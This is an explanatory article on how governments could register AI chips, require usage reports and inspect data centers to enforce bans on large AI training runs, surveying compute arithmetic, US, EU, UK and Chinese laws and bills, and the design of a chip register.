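# National registration and inspection of AI chips and data centers to detect prohibited training

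## Why a regulator would count AI chips

National registration and inspection of AI chips is a proposed way to enforce a law that bans or limits some kinds of AI training. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Under the proposal, anyone who holds a large stock of these chips must register them with the government, data center and cloud operators must report what the chips do and for whom, and inspectors may enter the buildings to check. Training a powerful model takes so much arithmetic that only a large number of chips can finish it within months, and that many chips are hard to hide and fairly easy to count. Most of the researchers who worked out the details had treaties between rival states in mind. Policing domestic companies is easier in that the government already has courts, fines and record-keeping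 laws, but harder in that it must respect the rights of the people it inspects.

### What training consumes

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very long list of numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, and the model is useless until training adjusts them. For each training example, the computer measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as thousands or millions of these updates, carried out on hundreds or thousands of chips over weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results throughout, so developers use very fast networks to link them into a cluster, a group of chips that can work on one task.

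A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. FLOP/s, which is often confused with FLOP, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A run's total rises with the number of weights in the model and the amount of training data. Developers have kept raising this total because models improved fairly predictably as it rose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the total for notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010.

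Four quantities give the total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in use. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 1,000 H100s performs 1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, operations per second. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A single H100 would need 80 years, which is why large runs need many chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times larger, needs 100,000 H100s to finish in 29 days.

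The 40% utilization figure is an assumption. The real figure depends on the model, the software and the network, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable utilization for a given job as an unsolved research problem. An H100 also works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the same run could take about 15 days in 8-bit format. A regulator can avoid some of this uncertainty by calculating an upper limit. If 1,000 H100s ran at peak speed for a full year, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit format or 6 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. A company that holds only those chips therefore cannot have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations that year.

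Chips differ in speed, so a count needs a common measure. This is usually the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing speed as a number of H100s. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit speeds usually gives about the same ratio, because chips generally process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The measure is based on specifications, so it can differ from real performance, but it is accurate enough for rough comparisons. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so the 1,000-chip cluster in the example was less than one ten-thousandth of the world's stock.

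### Chips compared with code, data and people

Developing an AI model takes computing hardware, training data, algorithms (the methods, written as code, that turn data into weights) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues rated each input on how easy it is to detect from outside, to deny to others and to measure, and on how few suppliers it has. Hardware rated high on all four criteria, and no other input rated high on any. These ratings are judgments, not measurements.

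Chips are easier to count than the other inputs to AI training. A chip can be in only one building at a time, and while one user occupies its capacity, nobody else can use it. Code and data are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost, so no count of copies can ever be complete. Counting researchers would not capture their skill, and government monitoring of what they think and whom they work with quickly raises civil liberties problems.

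AI chips are also expensive, so buying them leaves financial records. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The chips also use a lot of power. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which is roughly the average draw of an American home. From the server figure, Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. A cluster of 100,000 chips stands out on any electricity grid, though a cluster of 1,000 is much less noticeable.

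The concentrated supply chain may be the strongest point in the proposal's favor. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government can therefore start its count at a few factories. Ownership is also concentrated, though less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

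Baker and colleagues considered counting electricity instead of chips, but rejected it because power has so many other uses. A regulator who tried to account for every megawatt would intrude on far more people than one who accounted for AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also argue against relying on a search for data centers, because secret sites can be hard to find, several sites can sometimes work together as one, and chips are closer to the activity the law regulates.

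The remaining argument for counting chips is timing. A finished training run produces a file of weights. Shavit points out that people can copy this file undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. A regulator therefore has the best chance of stopping a dangerous model before training is finished, while the developer still needs thousands of chips.

AI chips can be counted, but governments do not yet know where they all are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public information, traced about 78% of the world's leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The remainder includes hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, with no known owner. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, found that neither the sellers nor the US Department of Commerce had any reliable way to learn who held exported chips after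 delivery.

### The same chips do lawful work

Even a perfect count would not show that anyone broke the law, because AI chips do several kinds of work and most of it would be legal under almost any ban.

The largest division is between training and inference. Inference means running a finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question, write a program or label an image. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a popular service produces answers for hundreds of millions of people, so the total is very large. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI divided its computing capacity in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. Research and development includes more than training new products. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments, and the smaller part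 went to final training runs.

Training has several stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text, images or sound from a vast general collection. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical records or polite conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that the later stages typically took much less computation than pre-training. Legislators should not rely on that, because a law that counted only pre-training would leave out reinforcement learning, which is now the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Reinforcement learning also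 blurs the line between training and inference, since the model has to produce the attempts before they can be scored.

An operator can switch a cluster of AI chips from one job to another by loading different software. Shavit points out that a model meant for public benefit and a model meant for crime need the same hardware, and differ at most in code and data. Holding 50,000 H100s is therefore evidence only that a company could carry out a large training run.

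### Three duties and the question each answers

The proposal therefore has more than one part. The first duty is to register chips, so that the regulator knows who holds them, how many and where. The register supplies the first two factors in the formula above, number and peak speed, which put an upper limit on the computing each holder could have done. How large a holding must be to trigger the duty is a separate problem.

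The second duty is to report what the chips were used for and for whom. These reports supply the other two factors, utilization and time. They matter especially because owners and users are often different companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A register that listed only owners would therefore show two of the world's largest developers as holding few chips.

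The third duty is to admit inspectors, who check whether the register and the reports are true. Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways they might not be: an operator may describe a job falsely, leave a job out of its report on a cluster the government knows about, or have a whole cluster the government does not know about. An operator may also report a forbidden job accurately and hope nobody notices, but a careful reader of the reports can catch that without an inspection. Someone who wants to break the law will pick the method least likely to be discovered, so the system is about as good as its weakest part, and even excellent inspections of registered sites do little to detect an unregistered one.

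The accounts would have to leave only small gaps. The 10²⁴ run in the example takes about 700,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). An operator with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so if its reports leave a tenth of them unexplained, the entire run could fit in the gap. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe the operator's task as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation, which they concede is hard.

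Shavit's 2023 paper gave the idea its present form. It proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, that developers keep records inspectors could use to check those snapshots, and that governments track new chips from the factory so that nobody could collect them in secret. Shavit had both domestic regulators and treaty inspectors in mind. Several longer studies then developed the plan. Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside the chip to protection for whistleblowers. They judged that the methods relying on people could start with little preparation, but that the technical ones needed substantial research first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combined registries, licenses and limits built into the hardware into a plan for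 halting large training runs altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals in 2026 and found that they focused more on watching known chips than on finding hidden ones.

### Bans on computation and bans on capability

How much chip records can prove depends on how the law defines prohibited training. The law could limit computation, so that nobody may use more than a stated number of FLOP on a model without a permit. Or it could limit capability, so that nobody may train a model that can, for instance, give effective help with building a biological weapon, or that scores above a set mark on a test. Chip records are directly relevant to a computation limit because regulators can use them to estimate the FLOP used. Under a capability limit, the records can show who could have trained such a model and which runs deserve a closer look, but somebody then has to test the model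 itself.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on computation because capability tests find only the dangers that testers thought to look for, while a FLOP limit can stop a run before the dangerous model exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the more modest claim that training computation is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. That makes it a good filter, but probably not an adequate sole test of a crime.

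Capability is also hard to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that the measured ability of AI agents changes with the amount of computation they may spend on a task, so a model could pass or fail a legal limit depending on how much computation the examiner allowed. Developers have also discussed limits based on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan notes that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning. Regulators also could not determine pre-training loss from chip records.

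A FLOP limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports McCandlish's warning that relying only on a limit at that level could miss capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and concludes that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they were not already. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but as training becomes more efficient, models that strong will also fall below the limit.

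Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit on training computation whenever capability tests show that a model has reached a given level of performance with less computation than before. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies 100,000 H100s for a month, and a run of 10²⁵ occupies 10,000. Each tenfold cut in the limit therefore means that a cluster a tenth of the size could break the law in the same time, so the register has to include clusters that small.

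## Reporting and inspection laws enacted or proposed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and it remained in effect for fifteen months. It directed the US Department of Commerce to collect reports from two groups. Developers of the most powerful models had to describe their training runs, the protection of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired or held a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order also called for rules on identifying foreign cloud customers.

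The order counted a cluster as large enough only if its machines were in a single data center, shared a fast network and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. A cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for models, in about a month.

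In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have to report any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and answer the Bureau's questions within 30 days. Advance notice was probably the most useful part, since a regulator can do little about a model once its weights exist. The Bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

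Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have missed a lot of computing capacity. It measured each site separately, so a company with five sites of 40,000 H100s each would have had no cluster to report, although any one of those sites could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a week. A U.S. Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress used the same figure of 10²⁰ to define a "covered data center". That threshold suited a time when lawmakers worried about a handful of giant runs, but it would be much too high for a law with a lower limit on training.

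### The Defense Production Act

Trump's revocation of the order did not affect the statute it relied on, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) entitles the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," to require reports and the keeping of records, and to inspect books, records, "premises or property." Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

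On its face, one sentence in section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require reports, inspect records and enter premises, so a future president could order cluster reports again without asking Congress. But officials must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. The inquiry must also serve the administration of the Act, which includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A survey of who holds large clusters fits that purpose reasonably well, but policing a ban on training fits it badly because the Act contains no such ban. A $10,000 fine is negligible to a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, so enforcement would depend mostly on the threat of prison. The section's wording does not settle whether the Constitution requires an inspector to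 get a warrant.

Most of the Act also expires periodically unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the end date as September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law then extended the Act. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap was signed in early September, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026) includes the extension. The administration was still directing money through the Act in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Act is therefore in force at the start of December 2026, but the stopgap's funding and several of its other extensions end on December 11, so the Act may need another renewal within days. A pending bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization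 Act of 2026*, would extend the Act by five years.

The Defense Production Act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Section 705 might remain in force during a lapse, because its wording extends the power for two years after the Act ends. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include section 705 in its list of provisions exempt from the expiry date. A company that received an order during a lapse would have at least an argument for refusing.

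### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) in September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and clear rules in place. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

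Under the charter, companies would submit plans to the department before development and obtain its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). For a regulator that also had chip records, the plans would be useful mainly for comparison with those records. For instance, the regulator would have reason to ask about a cluster of 10,000 H100s with no plan on file.

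The bill's other main prohibition concerns capability. Del Schlangen (2026) notes in the magazine Reason that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, because the sponsors themselves describe current models as having some of these traits. To enforce the ban on possession, inspectors would have to examine stored weights, which fit on ordinary drives and can't be found by counting chips. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, which could worry a cloud operator that stores a customer's model and ignores obvious warning signs.

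Reports differ on how much access the department would have to data centers. In November 2026, Futurism described that access as complete. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is vaguer. It lists monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence among the department's tasks, but mentions no right to enter buildings. Monitoring could mean that developers send in test results, whereas complete access would let officials see which jobs a cluster is running, including those of customers who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

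Under Sanders and Casar's bill, people could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress soon, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself. If the original bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

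### Other bills in Congress

Sanders had already proposed an explicit inspection power in March 2026. His Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop work on new or upgraded AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Meanwhile, the secretary of energy would publish a quarterly report on every AI data center and could use subpoenas, written questions and inspections to obtain and verify the information.

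Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale," which the bill doesn't define. A site also qualifies if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take 20 kilowatts each. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack exceed 20 kilowatts. Twenty megawatts would power about 15,700 H100s, not counting the power used by cooling and other equipment, and that many chips could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under three weeks.

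The Senate bill's list of sites would be a good start for a chip register, but its quarterly reports would not have to include the number of chips, the customers or the work done. They would cover energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, financing and subsidies. An energy inspector could come across a prohibited training run and have no reason to record it. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. A House version, which LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates to June 24, 2026, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

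The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would require some AI developers to register with the Commerce Department. A company would have to register if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and if over three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would list the company's owners, offices and contact people, but not its chips or data centers. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day.

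Registered developers would also have to send Commerce a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours. Private firms would do the detailed checking, with an independent auditor visiting each developer once a year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a licensed verification organization that reports at least every six months. The verifiers could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, but they would be assessing how well the company manages risk rather than checking whether it ran an undeclared job.

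The FRONTIER Act would also be hard to adapt to more efficient training. Commerce could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it, and would have to consider an increase every two years. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models already fall below that level. The clause is meant to keep small companies out, which is reasonable, but a training ban that included it would cover fewer and fewer capable models.

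Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed more intrusive scrutiny of the models themselves. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers developers from the moment they start a training run above 10²⁶ operations. They would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over anything the department requested, including code, training data, weights and architecture details. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fines at $1 million a day or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* because the government would learn essentially everything about the most advanced systems before their release. That access would be a strong way to enforce a limit on capability, but the bill depends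 on developers coming forward. It has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025.

### Europe and China

The European Union already has several of these powers in force, under laws that different officials administer. Under its AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The company must also keep technical documentation that includes the computation used and the training time.

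Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the Union, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, through a programming interface or other technical means, and ask for source code. Companies that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the Commission has already sent Article 91 requests to more than 30 AI companies.

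Neither article lets officials enter a data center, and both are aimed at companies that place models on the European market. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer who trained a model and kept it private could dispute whether it had any obligations to the Commission. A ban on training would have to cover unreleased models, since the developers of greatest concern may not plan to release anything.

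The EU's energy law is more helpful for compiling a list of data centers. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a follow-up regulation of 2024 require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year to a European database. That is enough power for about 390 H100s, which would need two years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the law covers far smaller sites than any of the American proposals would. Operators report the location, owner, installed power, energy and water use, and some measures of server and storage capacity. They do not have to report the number or type of AI chips, the public sees only aggregated figures, and sites used for defense are exempt.

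The right to enter data centers comes from cybersecurity law. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires data center and cloud companies to register with national authorities, and lets those authorities inspect the large ones on site. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add data centers to the country's network security regulations. Those regulations let inspectors enter business premises at reasonable times.

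The British bill as introduced covers data centers that serve outside customers from 1 megawatt, but those that a company runs only for itself from 10 megawatts. For a training ban, these thresholds are roughly the wrong way round, because a developer with something to hide would prefer a private site, and 10 megawatts is enough for about 7,800 H100s, which can complete 10²⁵ operations in five or six weeks. The drafters were concerned instead about attacks, which can shut down hospitals and banks if they hit a shared data center but mostly hurt the owner if they hit a private one. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the UK and the US each have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI.

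In China, companies that sell data center services need a telecommunications license. Operators of important computer systems must register them with the police under the cybersecurity law, and police rules from 2018 allow officers to enter data center machine rooms for security inspections. Developers of public chatbots register their services and algorithms with the internet regulator. None of these rules requires a count of AI chips. The industry ministry came somewhat closer to such a count in 2025 with a plan to give public computing resources common identifiers, so that customers could find and use spare capacity across the country. A regulator could later use this inventory, but private clusters that don't sell computing time would have little reason to appear in it.

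### Powers in force and powers that need a new law

| Measure | Written for | Government entry to sites | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | AI safety and defense | Only through section 705 | Order revoked; rule unfinished |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Defense industry | Yes | In force, subject to renewal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI safety | Complete, according to Futurism | Bill |
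| Data center moratorium bill | Energy, jobs and AI safety | Yes | Bill, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | AI safety | Audits by private firms | Bill |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | AI safety | Developers hand over materials | Bill, in committee |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | AI safety | No, but access to the model | In force |
| EU energy reporting | Energy | No | In force |
| EU NIS2 directive | Cybersecurity | Yes | In force, through national laws |
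| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Cybersecurity | Yes | Introduced November 2025 |
| Chinese police inspection rules | Cybersecurity | Yes | In force |

Within months, an American president could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to order reports on where the large clusters are. The European Commission can already ask a developer how much computation a model took, and European energy officials already have the addresses of most sizable data centers. Export law adds a little more information, since the Commerce Department can demand records from exporters and check on shipments abroad. Two bills, the Chip Security Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would help it combat smuggling.

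Governments would still need new laws to prohibit the training, to require ongoing declarations of the number and location of AI chips and regular reports on their use, and to give inspectors a right to enter data centers to check those reports. Stretching existing powers to cover this would be risky. A cybersecurity inspector has authority to check locks, networks and backup plans, so a company could fairly object if the same visit turned into a search of its training jobs. Using energy data poses a similar problem because operators supplied it under rules that restrict its publication and further use. Existing laws are most useful for helping a new regulator locate data centers.

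## What a chip register records and who must file

A register can list individual chips or whole clusters. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, would have the US Commerce Department keep an entry for every exported AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, instead proposes a register of clusters, in which each entry lists the chips inside. The proposal is a draft treaty led by the United States and China, but its register would work much the same way under a national law, because each government would first have to collect declarations from its own companies. Listing clusters takes fewer filings, but a regulator needs a list of individual chips to notice that a chip is missing.

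### From factory to destruction

The table lists the records for one H100 over its lifetime. CNAS would require owners to report resale, loss and destruction. Scher and colleagues would also require advance notice of transfers and official supervision of destruction. The other rows fill the gaps with records that companies mostly keep already.

| Event | Who files | What the entry contains | Second record |
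|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip company | Serial number, public key, model, speed | Factory test logs, deliveries of memory |
| First sale | Seller, with the buyer's confirmation | Both companies, the buyer's real owners, delivery address | Invoice, bank payment, customs form |
| Installation | Data center operator | Building, server, network links | Delivery note, remote location check |
| Resale | Seller, with the buyer's confirmation | New owner, destination, date | Payment, shipping record |
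| Repair | Operator | Number of the chip removed and of its replacement | Manufacturer's warranty log |
| Loss or theft | Owner | Date, place, circumstances | Police report, insurance claim |
| Destruction | Owner | Serial number, method, date | Certificate from an official witness |

A second record of a sale is most useful when someone with different interests keeps it. A genuine buyer has no reason to confirm the purchase of chips that never arrived, so a seller can't easily invent a customer to explain missing stock. The seller could still set up a shell company to pose as the buyer, so the entry should name the people who ultimately own the buyer.

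Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chips from the factories that make the processor and its memory through testing, packaging and assembly. If registration began only at the sale, a manufacturer could sell chips without ever giving them a number.

A cryptographic identity is harder to fake than a printed serial number, which is easy to copy. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and files a matching public key in the register. To test the chip, an inspector sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Inspectors could do this over the internet, and they could also estimate the chip's location by timing its replies to servers in several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the private key could fake the location, so chips would probably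 need better protection against tampering first. The Chip Security Act may provide another record of location. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, it would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorized places but forbids back doors and kill switches.

CNAS proposes to test the register by random sampling. Every two weeks, officials would draw identification numbers and require the owners to mail in the matching chips at short notice. If N of the S chips on the register are missing, the number of draws that gives a probability p of hitting at least one missing chip is

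draws = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million registered chips are missing, checking 229 at random gives a 90% chance of finding that at least one is gone. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, which is very few for a stock of that size. If only 1,000 chips were missing, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, the same chance of detection would take about 2,300 checks. Sampling from the register cannot detect chips that were never registered.

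Reporting working chips as broken may be the easiest way to hide them, because AI chips fail often. CNAS estimates that about 5% of A100s, the H100's predecessor, fail each year under heavy use in data centers. The estimate is rough, and chips in an older supercomputer failed at about 28% a year. An operator with 100,000 chips that lost 5,000 in a year could therefore plausibly report 10,000 failures. The 5,000 working chips falsely reported as broken could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. Scher and colleagues propose counting a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and banning the sale of salvaged parts without permission. They also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them over.

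### Owners, operators and leased chips

CNAS would make the owner responsible for each chip, even when another firm has it. The regulator would then know whom to fine, but the owner may know little about the chip. Suppose a lender owns 20,000 H100s and leases them to a cloud company, which keeps them in a landlord's building and rents them to an AI developer. The lender has the serial numbers on its invoices, but only the cloud company knows for certain where the chips are. Under a rule like Executive Order 14110, which covered anyone who acquired or held a large cluster, the lender and the cloud company might each have assumed that the other would report.

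It would be better to require both the owner and the operator to file. The owner would register the chips and name the lessee. The operator, meaning the company that can physically move the chips, would register their location and every move. Officials could compare the two lists by serial number and ask about any chip that appeared on only one. The landlord would not have to count chips but should have to name its tenants on request. A developer that rents computing time by the hour never takes possession of a chip, so the cloud company should name it in its usage reports instead. A developer that leases the whole cluster for years and runs it with its own staff should file as the operator.

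### The 16-chip line

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that existed before the agreement, it would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP, since many of those models already took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and people have copies of their weights. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor them. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. An operation on 8-bit numbers would count the same as one on 16-bit numbers, so a developer could not halve the total by changing format.

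The register would cover every cluster with more computing speed or total memory than 16 H100 chips. Governments would file the location, type, quantity and network links of the chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to house them in monitored buildings. Small clusters might have to move to a larger data center, where their owners would use them remotely.

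Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At 40% utilization and 16-bit speed, they take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which shortens these times to about a week and two years. The next table uses the first set of assumptions.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
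|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The last row corresponds to the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in Executive Order 14110, roughly 6,300 times the 16-chip line. A cluster just below that threshold could do enough training in one working day to break the draft agreement's ban.

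Legislators can work backwards from the training limit to the size of cluster that the register must include:

smallest cluster = FLOP limit ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilization × longest plausible run in seconds)

For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and a run of up to a year, this gives about 800 H100s on the slower assumptions and 320 on the faster ones. For a limit of 10²⁴, it gives 80 or 32. Sixteen chips is therefore a cautious threshold even for the draft agreement's own ban, and much lower than a ban at 10²⁵ would need at first. The calculation covers only a single cluster, so a developer could get around a threshold based on it by splitting a run among several sites.

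A low registration threshold is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect officials to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. For the smallest clusters, a register would depend heavily on owners reporting them.

### Consumer graphics cards

Scher and colleagues see no sharp boundary between AI chips and other processors. Their definition includes any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and the draft counts it by total speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has about a third of the H100's speed by the draft's measure, so 48 of them reach the threshold of 16 H100s. An animation studio or a large gaming café might own that many. These cards lack the H100's fast links to other chips, which makes them much worse for large training runs than H100s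 with the same total speed.

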